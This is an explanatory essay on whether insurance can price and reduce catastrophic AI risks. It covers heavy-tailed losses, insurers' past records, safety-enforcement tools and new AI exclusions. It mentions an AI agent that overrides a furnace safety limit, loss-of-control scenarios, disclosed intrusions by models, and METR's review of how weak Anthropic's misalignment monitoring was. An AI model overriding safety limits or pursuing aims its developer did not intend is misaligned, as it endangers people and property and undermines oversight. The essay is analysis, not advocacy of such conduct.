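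Real losses have a ceiling, because the world has a finite amount of wealth to lose. But the average yearly loss this formula gives depends almost entirely on where that ceiling is. The average is about $62 million if the worst possible accident costs $1 billion, and about $2 billion if it costs $1 trillion. Ibragimov and Walden (2007) argue in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that treating losses as unlimited can still be a reasonable approximation when the number of risks is small compared with the size of the largest possible loss.

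A policy limit removes most of this difficulty for the insurer. To price a $1 billion layer, it needs to know how likely an accident is to reach the layer and how far into it the loss might go, but not whether the worst accidents would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. The price therefore doesn't reflect that difference.

Sharing risks, the usual way for insurers to cover more of the tail, can make them more likely to fail when losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose that ten insurers each cover one independent risk of the kind just described, and that each fails if it has to pay more than $10 billion. Each then has a 1% chance of failing. If they share all their losses equally, they fail when the total exceeds $100 billion. Each of the ten risks has about a 0.32% chance of causing a loss that large by itself, so the combined chance is about 3.2%. Pooling has therefore roughly tripled each insurer's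 chance of failing, and they now all fail at the same time.

The result depends on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. If the chance of a loss exceeding x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, then sharing among n insurers multiplies each one's chance of failing by roughly n¹⁻ᵃ, at least for very large losses. In the example a is one half, so pooling makes each insurer more likely to fail. If a were 2, pooling among the same ten insurers would cut each one's chance of failing to about a tenth. The dividing line is a = 1, and at or below that value losses have no finite average.

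A much bigger pool could still work because real losses have an upper limit. If no accident could cost more than $500 billion, a pool of 200 such insurers could pay $2 trillion. It would fail only if one year's losses exceeded the cost of four worst-case accidents, and the chance of that is far below 1%. An insurer is therefore safest in a pool of 200 but safer alone than in a pool of ten, so no insurer wants to be among the first ten to join.

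In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model a market in which insurers may refuse to sell catastrophe cover, or to share it through reinsurance, even though the market as a whole has enough capacity to spread the risk fully. They call this a nondiversification trap. It can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning that their owners can lose only what they put in. They see a possible role for a central agency in getting insurers to act together.

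Even an agency like that would have trouble finding 200 independent AI risks to pool. But nobody has shown that AI losses have tails this heavy, and there have been too few large ones to fit any curve with confidence. The trap also matters less if each insurer's share has a low limit, because then no single accident can ruin the pool.

### How insurers have done with other catastrophes

Insurers have sold some cover against catastrophic risks for decades, although theory suggests they should struggle with such risks. Trout looks at four cases and concludes that insurers do fairly well with "known unknowns", which they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with "unknown unknowns", which they have not thought of.

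Insurers judge their pricing mainly by the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. Trout gives a typical target of 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests that they charged too much.

Cyber insurance has mostly done well by this measure. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses and WannaCry about $60 million, yet the industry's loss ratio for the year was only 32.4%. Among the specialist insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only the worst performers paid out more than they collected in premiums between 2015 and 2017, and they usually recovered within a year or two. CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no big rise in prices afterwards.

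The bad years were 2020 and 2021, when loss ratios jumped and insurers quickly raised their prices. Trout attributes the losses to a failure to foresee the pandemic, during which criminals exploited public fear and the sudden move to working from home. That seems generous to cyber insurers, who already knew about criminal hacking but misjudged how much of it there would be. A known unknown can produce just this kind of error. The record also provides little evidence about the worst cases. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber loss would cost American insurers $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Cyber insurers have stayed profitable partly by excluding or capping such losses.

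Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had models of epidemics and European rules required them to hold capital against one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many of these insurers thought their contracts excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Trout gives no loss ratios for either group.

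Nuclear insurance is Trout's strongest example. American insurers formed a pool in the 1950s that has been profitable ever since, although its maximum cover has barely grown after inflation. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

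That comparison may also make the insurers look more foresighted than they were. Anyone who treated the whole $90 million premium in the earlier example as expected claims would infer a 9% chance of loss when the true chance was 1%. If the 1981 study did not remove the risk load, some of the insurers' apparent foresight was the cost of capital. But a ninefold error could not explain all of a fiftyfold gap. Since the study, American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another core meltdown, while a rate of one in 400 would have produced about ten. The insurers erred on the high side, which kept them solvent, though better safety may account for much of the difference.

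Insurers did worst at pricing terrorism. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage, and were the most expensive event in insurance history at the time. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

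But it is hard to call terrorism an unknown unknown. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* points out that al Qaeda had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and that the Oklahoma City bombing followed in 1995. Insurers knew that terrorists attacked large buildings, but they neither charged for the risk nor excluded it. They failed to imagine the scale. If every danger that insurers neglect counts as unforeseen, then the claim that they price unforeseen dangers badly is true by definition.

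Whether insurers focused on a danger explains the four cases better than how much they knew about it. Life and nuclear insurers each studied a particular danger and held capital for it, and nuclear insurers also capped what they would pay. Insurers of office towers and restaurants took on terrorism and lockdowns as part of policies they had priced for other risks. Under this explanation, Trout's advice to search for new threats and force insurers to consider them should still help. Trout also doubts that any other institution would have done better, because governments and markets missed the same events.

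Loss ratios are a poor test of how well insurers price the largest losses. The $1 billion layer with a $90 million premium would have a loss ratio of zero in 99 years out of 100 and about 1,111% in the other. Its long-run average would be 11%, which looks like overcharging even though the premium only just covers expected claims and capital. If the true annual chance of a claim were 5% instead of 1%, the insurer would still have a 60% chance of going its first ten years without a claim, and its pricing would look sound.

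### Which kind of risk each AI hazard is

Underwriters already recognise copyright claims, defamation and bad advice as risks, and lawsuits are starting to provide figures for pricing them. Pricing these risks should become routine, though a single large settlement can still push losses above the estimate. A faulty update to a popular model is less familiar but resembles the CrowdStrike failure. An insurer can count how many of its customers rely on the model and estimate what a day without it would cost them.

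An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is also a recognised danger. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario for a cyberattack on the American grid, and Trout lists its estimate of the economic damage as just over $1 trillion over five years. Insurers therefore have some idea of the size of the loss, but they know much less about how much AI raises the probability of an attack. Past attacks are a poor guide to that probability if attackers' tools improve every few months.

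The risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon is harder to price. Insurers can borrow models of how a disease spreads, but they have no comparable way to estimate how many people would try to make such a weapon, or how often the AI's help would turn a failed attempt into a successful one. They would also have to guess whether a court would make the developer pay. Each guess adds to the ambiguity load, and a reinsurer that suspects the developer knows more than it admits may refuse to quote a price.

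Loss of control over an AI system fits Trout's categories least well. It is not an unknown unknown, since Anthropic warned its investors about existential risks. But while nuclear underwriters could trace how a pump failure might lead to a meltdown, and could inspect the pump, nobody has an equally reliable account of how a misbehaving model would lead to a catastrophe. The intrusions into outside systems that Anthropic disclosed may show some of the early steps, but underwriters can't use them to estimate the annual probability of the whole sequence. Terrorism after 2001 is probably the closest match. According to Trout, underwriters of terrorism risk put little trust in their models but consider them better than nothing.

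Nobody can list unforeseen AI losses in advance, but the pandemic suggests where they might appear. Lockdowns hurt cyber insurers by sending office workers home. Companies that hand routine work to AI agents could similarly change the risks covered by policies that never mention AI, such as those for employee theft or professional mistakes. Courts can also create unexpected losses. People breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the insurers that had covered the companies responsible faced lawsuits decades later.

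Insurers do not always price the dangers they recognise. In the 1990s, the millennium bug, a fault that could make computers misread the year 2000, was so widely reported that no insurer could overlook it. According to Trout, insurers pressed customers to fix their systems and also went to great lengths to exclude the losses from their policies.

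## How insurers enforce safety conditions, and how well it has worked

Pressure like that over the millennium bug succeeds only if the insurer can tell which customers have done the work. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and a shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue described how insurers influence safety. Some of the tools they list require an insurer to know much more about its customer than others do.

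### The tools and what they require

The most basic tool is a premium that varies with the risk. To set one, the insurer needs facts that it can check in advance and that predict losses, such as a customer's equipment or past claims. Car insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who fit LoJack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. The device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, which benefits an insurer with many customers but not the owner who fits it.

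A deductible requires much less information because it applies however careful the customer was. The insurer only has to know how large the loss is. But the deductible must be large enough to matter to the customer. The $10 million deductible in the imaginary tower equals about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

Insurers can also make cover conditional on a particular precaution. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which makes employees confirm a login with a second proof, such as a code on their phone. Trout suggests insurers could require AI companies to protect their products against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The insurer has to be able to check for the precaution both when it sells the policy and during the year, since a customer can switch it off.

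Inspections can reveal what a questionnaire misses. Pollution insurers send engineers to check how landfills are built and how they dispose of waste, and nuclear insurers base premiums partly on inspections of reactors. An inspector needs access to the site and enough expertise to recognise a hazard. Inspecting also exposes insurers to legal risk, because courts sometimes hold them liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer.

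An insurer needs almost no information to refuse a customer, since doubt is reason enough. CSIS says insurers already regulate AI "by withdrawal" instead of setting standards for it. But a refusal has little force if a competitor will take the customer. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports that in 1997 one American insurer refused to cover petrol stations with old bare-steel fuel tanks, while two others would cover such a station with three tanks for $3,800 or $5,610 a year. But the insurer that charged $3,800 charged only $825 for a station with new fibreglass tanks.

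Insurers can save on checking by refusing to pay claims from customers who misled them. The insurer accepts the answers on an application form and investigates them only if the customer later makes a claim. If it finds a false answer that affected its decision to offer cover or the price it charged, it can cancel the policy and pay nothing. It needs reliable records from before the accident to do this. The threat would not worry a rich developer much. Losing a $2 billion policy would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its roughly $223 billion in cash. If a poorer developer lost its cover, the people it had harmed might go unpaid.

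Insurers can promote safety through research and lobbying without monitoring individual customers. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Home insurers fund a laboratory that simulates hurricanes and hailstorms. Insurers can do this work when they have seen many similar losses, or can safely reproduce them, because they can then learn which designs prevent harm. If lobbying succeeds, the government enforces the precaution on everyone, including companies that buy no insurance.

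### Whether insurance reduces harm overall

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk and a government agency does not. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and attract customers. It can also offer a discount for a precaution instead of requiring it, so that a factory that can cut pollution cheaply will do so, while one that would find it expensive can pay the higher premium. Their examples include workers' compensation, the insurance that American employers carry for injuries at work. Some evidence suggests that basing premiums on past claims has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

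The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think that most of these measures only offset carelessness that insurance causes. A deductible makes customers more careful than full cover would, but they might have been more careful still with no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz therefore regard deductibles as the absence of insurance, not as a way for insurers to improve safety. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest.

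Suppose an uninsured developer would cause an average of $100 million of harm a year. Buying insurance makes it less careful, which raises the average to $120 million, and the insurer's conditions then lower it to $110 million. The conditions prevent $10 million of harm a year, but the public is still $10 million a year worse off than if the developer had stayed uninsured. To have what Trout calls a net regulatory effect, the insurer would have to bring the average below $100 million.

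Trout proposes a two-step test for when this is likely. The first step is to ask whether something already makes companies less careful than they should be, such as having too few assets to pay damages, racing against competitors or having overconfident founders. If nothing does, there is little for an insurer to correct. The second is to ask whether insurers would reduce this carelessness by more than their coverage adds to it. Trout expects insurers to try hardest when they specialise in one industry, have a few large customers and face high potential payouts. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

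The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm and that specialist insurers can be good at reducing it, but they doubt this happens often enough to base policy on.

### Monitored drivers and leaking fuel tanks

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American car insurer that offered discounts to customers who let it track their driving. Their data covered more than a million customers between 2012 and 2016, according to the NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, so comparing monitored drivers with the rest would exaggerate the benefit of monitoring. But those who signed up also became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

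That is a large improvement, but every driver in the study had insurance, so the study cannot show whether insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. The two findings are compatible, because insurance may make drivers less careful and monitoring may then undo some or all of the harm.

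The fuel tank study is better designed to test whether risk-based premiums prevent accidents. Federal rules issued in 1988 required American petrol stations to show they could pay at least $1 million for a leak from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide this cover. Owners paid a small flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year in such schemes, whatever the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

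Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more to buy but saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

Yin and colleagues examined 14 years of records on about 236,000 tanks in the three states. After Michigan switched to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. They estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in clean-up costs. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely. Inspectors in Michigan visited 30% to 40% of sites each year, and an owner who failed to report a leak faced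 a fine of $11,000 a day.

This study doesn't establish that insurance has a net regulatory effect on catastrophic pollution, though Trout counts it among the evidence. It compares private insurance with a public fund that charged everyone the same, so it cannot show what owners would have done with no cover. The leaks were also small, costing an average of $125,000 to clean up, while Trout's definition of a catastrophe starts at $100 million.

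Many of the tank owners were small businesses that could not have paid for a serious leak, so insurance may well have worked better than liability alone. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that it can also work better than fines, which small firms escape by going bankrupt, and safety rules, which firms ignore. But fuel tanks are an unusually easy case, because most serious leaks came from corrosion, and an underwriter could judge the danger fairly well from the tank's age and material.

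### Why cyber insurers have done less

Hackers change their methods when defences improve, which makes computer security much harder to judge than corrosion. Woods and Moore note in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that insurers can assess customers' security, prescribe precautions and help after an attack. In practice, insurers have used these powers weakly. Research quoted by Schneier in *On Cybersecurity Insurance* found that they paid more attention to a company's procedures than to its technical defences, and rarely wrote basic security measures into contracts. It also found that their discounts gave customers only a marginal reason to spend more on security.

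The low price of cyber insurance helps explain why. Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. A company with a $10 million limit would pay at most $50,000 a year, so a 20% discount would save it at most $10,000, which is not enough to pay for one security engineer.

Talesh, in a book on how insurers shape privacy and security practices, concludes that insurers' services are largely symbolic because they do not improve data security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, crediting insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Both could be right, because an insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not whether its staff would notice an unusual attack.

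Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are pessimistic about AI insurance because of this record. According to Trout, they argue that cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of individual companies and that AI insurers will find it harder still. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI premiums to depend mainly on things that are easy to verify, such as a company's size and the sectors that use its products.

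Insurers can make money without making anyone safer. The low loss ratios of cyber insurers before the pandemic show that they charged enough on average to cover claims. They did not need to know which customers had good security, as long as premiums from careful customers helped cover claims from careless ones.

### Reducing lawsuits instead of harm

A liability insurer can cut its costs by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe how lawyers came to run companies' responses to cyberattacks, partly because having lawyers in charge is supposed to keep the findings confidential. If nobody writes down why an attack succeeded, the victims' lawyers cannot use the explanation in court, but the company's engineers cannot learn from it either. Trout cites similar behaviour in employment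 insurance, where Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid discrimination suits rather than to treat their staff better.

An insurer's temptation to spend on legal defense instead of safety depends on the liability rule. Suppose a developer could prevent $6 million of expected harm by spending $2 million a year on better monitoring of its models. Under strict liability, a company owes damages for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so the monitoring would save its insurer up to $6 million. Under negligence, a developer that already took reasonable care would owe nothing for those accidents, so the monitoring would save its insurer nothing. The insurer would gain more by paying lawyers to show that the existing precautions were reasonable.

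Negligence law can even give an insurer a reason to oppose improvements. Courts tend to judge reasonable care by what other companies in the industry do. If one developer adopts better monitoring, a court might later find its competitors negligent for lacking it, and an insurer that covered all of them would face more claims. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring the worst companies up to the usual standard but to have much less interest in raising that standard.

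Ben-Shahar and Logue see a benefit in insurers turning negligence law's vague duty of reasonable care into specific instructions, which helps customers who don't know what the law expects of them. But the instructions will be only as strict as the courts are. Strict liability gives insurers a better reason to prevent harm, though it doesn't end all legal manoeuvring. Victims must still prove that a developer's model caused the harm, which is harder when the developer keeps few records.

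### Competitors that benefit without paying

Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that insurers may be unable to keep the benefits of their safety work. Suppose five insurers each cover one frontier developer, and a $4 million research project would cut each insurer's expected claims by $2 million. The project would save the five insurers $10 million in total, but an insurer that paid for it alone would lose $2 million. A competitor could also wait until an insurer has made a customer safer, then offer that customer a lower premium the next year.

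Jin and Vasserman found signs of this problem in car insurance. In their model, a rule letting drivers take their monitoring data to another insurer would give the original insurer less reason to collect the data, so it would monitor fewer drivers and customers would be worse off. Trout also cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

A monopoly creates a different danger because the insurer may benefit from keeping risks high. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that each insurer gains in the short term from making its customers safer, but insurers as a group need risk to persist because without it nobody would buy insurance. A single insurer for all frontier developers would have the group's incentive and the power to act on it. Trout notes that other scholars dispute whether insurers deliberately keep risks high. Competing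 car insurers have partly avoided both problems by jointly funding crash tests and publishing the results.

### What an underwriter could check at a frontier developer

An underwriter could easily learn some things about a frontier developer, but the facts that matter most for catastrophic risk are harder to check. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests setting premiums by the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety and capability tests, and how widely the developer releases the model. The insurer would reassess the policy after a major change during the year, such as a new training run or a decision to let anyone download the model. California's S.B. 53 also gives insurers a starting point by requiring large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, as Schwarcz and Wolff note.

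| What the underwriter wants to know | How it could check | What it still would not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How large the developer's operations are | Accounts and computing contracts | How dangerous they are for their size |
| Whether thieves could steal a model | Inspections and staged break-ins | Whether the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service |
| What the model can do | Tests by outside specialists | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
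| Whether staff would notice the model misbehaving | Activity records and planted test cases | Misbehaviour of a kind nobody thought to test for |
| Whether the model would act against its developer's wishes | Experiments and study of its inner workings | How it would behave with real power |

Even specialists with privileged access struggle with the last two rows. On 20 October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called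 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

An underwriter would have trouble turning those findings into a premium. If a model is safe mainly because of what it cannot do, that safety may disappear with the next model, which could arrive before the policy expires. The underwriter would also have little basis for giving Anthropic a discount for its safeguards. An underwriter who relied on published documents would have been too optimistic about Anthropic's monitoring, because examples withheld from the public led METR to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer would need the same access as METR, but the developer's lawyers might resist if victims could later obtain the insurer's notes.

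Some companies are trying to make these assessments cheaper by agreeing on standards. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, and to be certified, a company must pass an outside audit and technical tests. A certificate could help an underwriter decide whether to cover a company's customer-service agent. But AIUC-1 is a standard for products, so a certificate would be little help in judging whether a frontier developer might lose control of a model it has not released.

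AIUC has a commercial interest in the success of its standard. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the company with Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk and to provide cover. The employee also asks whether outside verification will turn into box-ticking. AIUC's founders also have ties to organisations an insurer would rely on or assess. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer, and that chief executive Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. These ties bring useful expertise but make it harder to call the assessments fully independent, even though METR's review was critical of Anthropic.

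Weil thinks the bigger problem is who pays the auditor. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor will lose business to a lenient one, much as credit-rating agencies came under pressure to rate bad securities highly before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil prefers a model closer to the early Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that started in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Those insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid when buildings burned down. By the same reasoning, AIUC-1 should be more reliable if whoever controls the standard also pays when a certified agent causes harm.

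But Weil concedes that this discipline fails for extreme catastrophes, where an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and having the government monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect.

Trout replies that insurers can do some good even if they cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. A premium based on a crude measure, such as the scale of a company's operations, would raise the cost of training and releasing more models. Competition may be pushing developers to train and release too many models too quickly, so a charge on scale could reduce the danger.

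The charge would have to be large to have that effect. If Anthropic paid 8% a year for a $2 billion policy, its premium would be $160 million, or about 0.24% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If doubling its operations also doubled its premium, the extra $160 million would hardly affect its decision to expand. Trout acknowledges that the major developers could easily afford premiums that insurers would consider very high. A charge many times larger might slow them down, but an insurer that can lose no more than $2 billion could not justify it by the claims it expects to pay.

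## AI exclusions in commercial policies

An insurer has a reason to check on a customer only if it would have to pay for the customer's accidents. Insurers wrote most business policies before generative AI was in common use, so the policies neither expressly cover AI losses nor exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have absorbed AI losses under traditional policies because those policies did not exclude them. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car accident, which ordinary general or product liability insurance often covers.

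Silent cover exposes an insurer to AI losses but does little for safety, because the insurer has not asked about AI or charged for it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. It also cites a July report from AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it has an interest in that finding.

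Insurers had the same problem with computer crime. About 20 years ago they realised that standard policies were covering losses from hacking and data breaches that they had never considered. This unintended cover became known as "silent cyber". ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses, and a separate cyber insurance market developed after that. As late as July 2019, Lloyd's had to order its members to state whether each policy included or excluded cyber losses.

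### What the new exclusions remove

Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional endorsements, or policy amendments, that insurers can use to exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, reports that all three define generative AI as any "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code.

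W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the wording, which excludes claims linked to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Its definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Berkley intends the exclusion for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers managers sued over how they ran the company; errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes; and fiduciary insurance, which covers the people who run employee benefit plans.

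Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent set the temperature of its furnaces. A software firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The agent overrides a safety limit and starts a fire, which destroys the factory and does $20 million of damage to a neighbour's warehouse. The manufacturer's property insurance would normally pay for the factory. Its general liability policy would normally pay for the damage to the warehouse, but an AI exclusion could remove that cover.

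| Exclusion | What it removes | Effect after the fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation or invasion of privacy) | The manufacturer's insurer can refuse to pay the neighbour |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The insurer still pays the neighbour |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | None for the manufacturer, but the software firm could lose cover if the neighbour sues it |
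| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Any claim linked to AI under a D&O, E&O or fiduciary policy | The manufacturer's directors lose cover if shareholders sue them for trusting the agent |

The difference in definitions would matter if the furnace had an older controller that predicted temperatures and adjusted a valve. The ISO wording might not apply because the controller writes no text or code, although an insurer could argue that a valve setting is a "response". Berkley's definition plainly includes the controller. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that, if courts read Berkley's definition literally, it could cover machine assistance that companies have used for years.

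According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the ISO exclusions apply whether a business built the AI tool or bought it, and even incidental use may trigger them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim.

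### How widely insurers have adopted them

Ordinary American insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators. A filing lets the insurer use an exclusion but does not add it to any policy. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched these filings and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of these records, or 58%, were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record.

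These numbers count filing records, so they don't show how many policies contain the exclusion. An insurer with several subsidiaries can create dozens of records by filing in each state and for each type of policy. CSIS counts just over 60 insurance groups that have filed, or nearly 70 records per group if both counts cover the same filings. A record "in force" means that the insurer may now use the exclusion, but the insurer may have added it to thousands of policies or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) may turn out to be right about commercial general liability (CGL) policies, but its evidence is the same 2,369 records.

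Large insurers are preparing to exclude AI. The same article lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among those that had filed exclusions by April, though AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. According to The Insurer (2025), few policies, if any, probably contained the ISO wording in October 2025. The broker Gallagher has since said that exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, according to Insurance News. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, still did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, the page title of *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as silent on AI.

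Reports conflict on AI exclusions in directors and officers (D&O) policies. Insurance Business' *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?* found that insurers had not adopted broad exclusions, while the law firm Lathrop GPM describes many insurers adopting absolute ones. Lawyers who advise policyholders see the worst wordings, so they may overestimate how common absolute exclusions are.

The filings also omit some exclusions because "surplus lines" insurers, which take on unusual or very large risks, usually don't have to file their wording. Some of these insurers adopted AI exclusions before the ISO forms existed. An insurer can also cover AI losses only up to a small part of the policy limit, or narrow its definitions without mentioning AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that customers may discover such changes only when they make a claim.

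To show how far insurers have retreated from AI risks, CSIS reproduces a table of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked "excluded". But one kind of policy is normally enough to cover a given loss, so even if each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one policy, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be exclusions. The same table shows that general and product liability policies still cover injuries and property damage from AI defects, which are among the losses that matter most for safety.

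Customers may also resist these exclusions. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) advises them to negotiate the wording, and a large customer can often switch insurers. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and that AI claims had been very limited so far (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Brokers work for insurance buyers, so his objection is unsurprising, but insurers that want Marsh's business have a reason to listen.

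### How courts may read "arising out of"

The manufacturer's insurer would have to show that the fire arose out of generative AI. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that "arose out of" is broader than businesses tend to expect, and that AI may not have to be the only cause of a loss. If the agent overrode the safety limit but the fire spread because the manufacturer had neglected its sprinklers, the insurer could still argue that the whole loss arose out of AI.

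The manufacturer could reply that American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer that wrote them. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have also ordered insurers to pay where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If the neighbour's lawsuit blames both the agent and the sprinklers, the insurer may have to pay to defend the manufacturer against the entire suit, even if it later owes only part of the damages or none.

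Courts have often refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover that a customer paid for. Policyholders will have a stronger case for applying this principle to AI exclusions as AI spreads. If a company uses AI in its hiring, advertising, accounts and machinery, almost any claim against it would have some connection to AI, so a broad exclusion would leave it with hardly any insurance. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, told investors that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many losses. A frontier developer would have the strongest case, since an absolute exclusion would remove cover for nearly everything it does.

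New exclusions may help customers with claims under older policies. If an insurer added an AI exclusion in 2026, a court might infer that its 2023 policy covered AI losses. But the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that, as of July, no leading case had interpreted the new wording.

CSIS worries that under Berkley's wording, a claimant's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. A lawyer might do this by mistake, but one who wants the insurer to pay has good reason to leave AI out. In the factory case, the neighbour's lawyer might blame only an overheated furnace and bad sprinklers. If many lawyers did this, court records would understate how often AI causes accidents, and underwriters would have even less data to learn from.

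### Older exclusions for catastrophes

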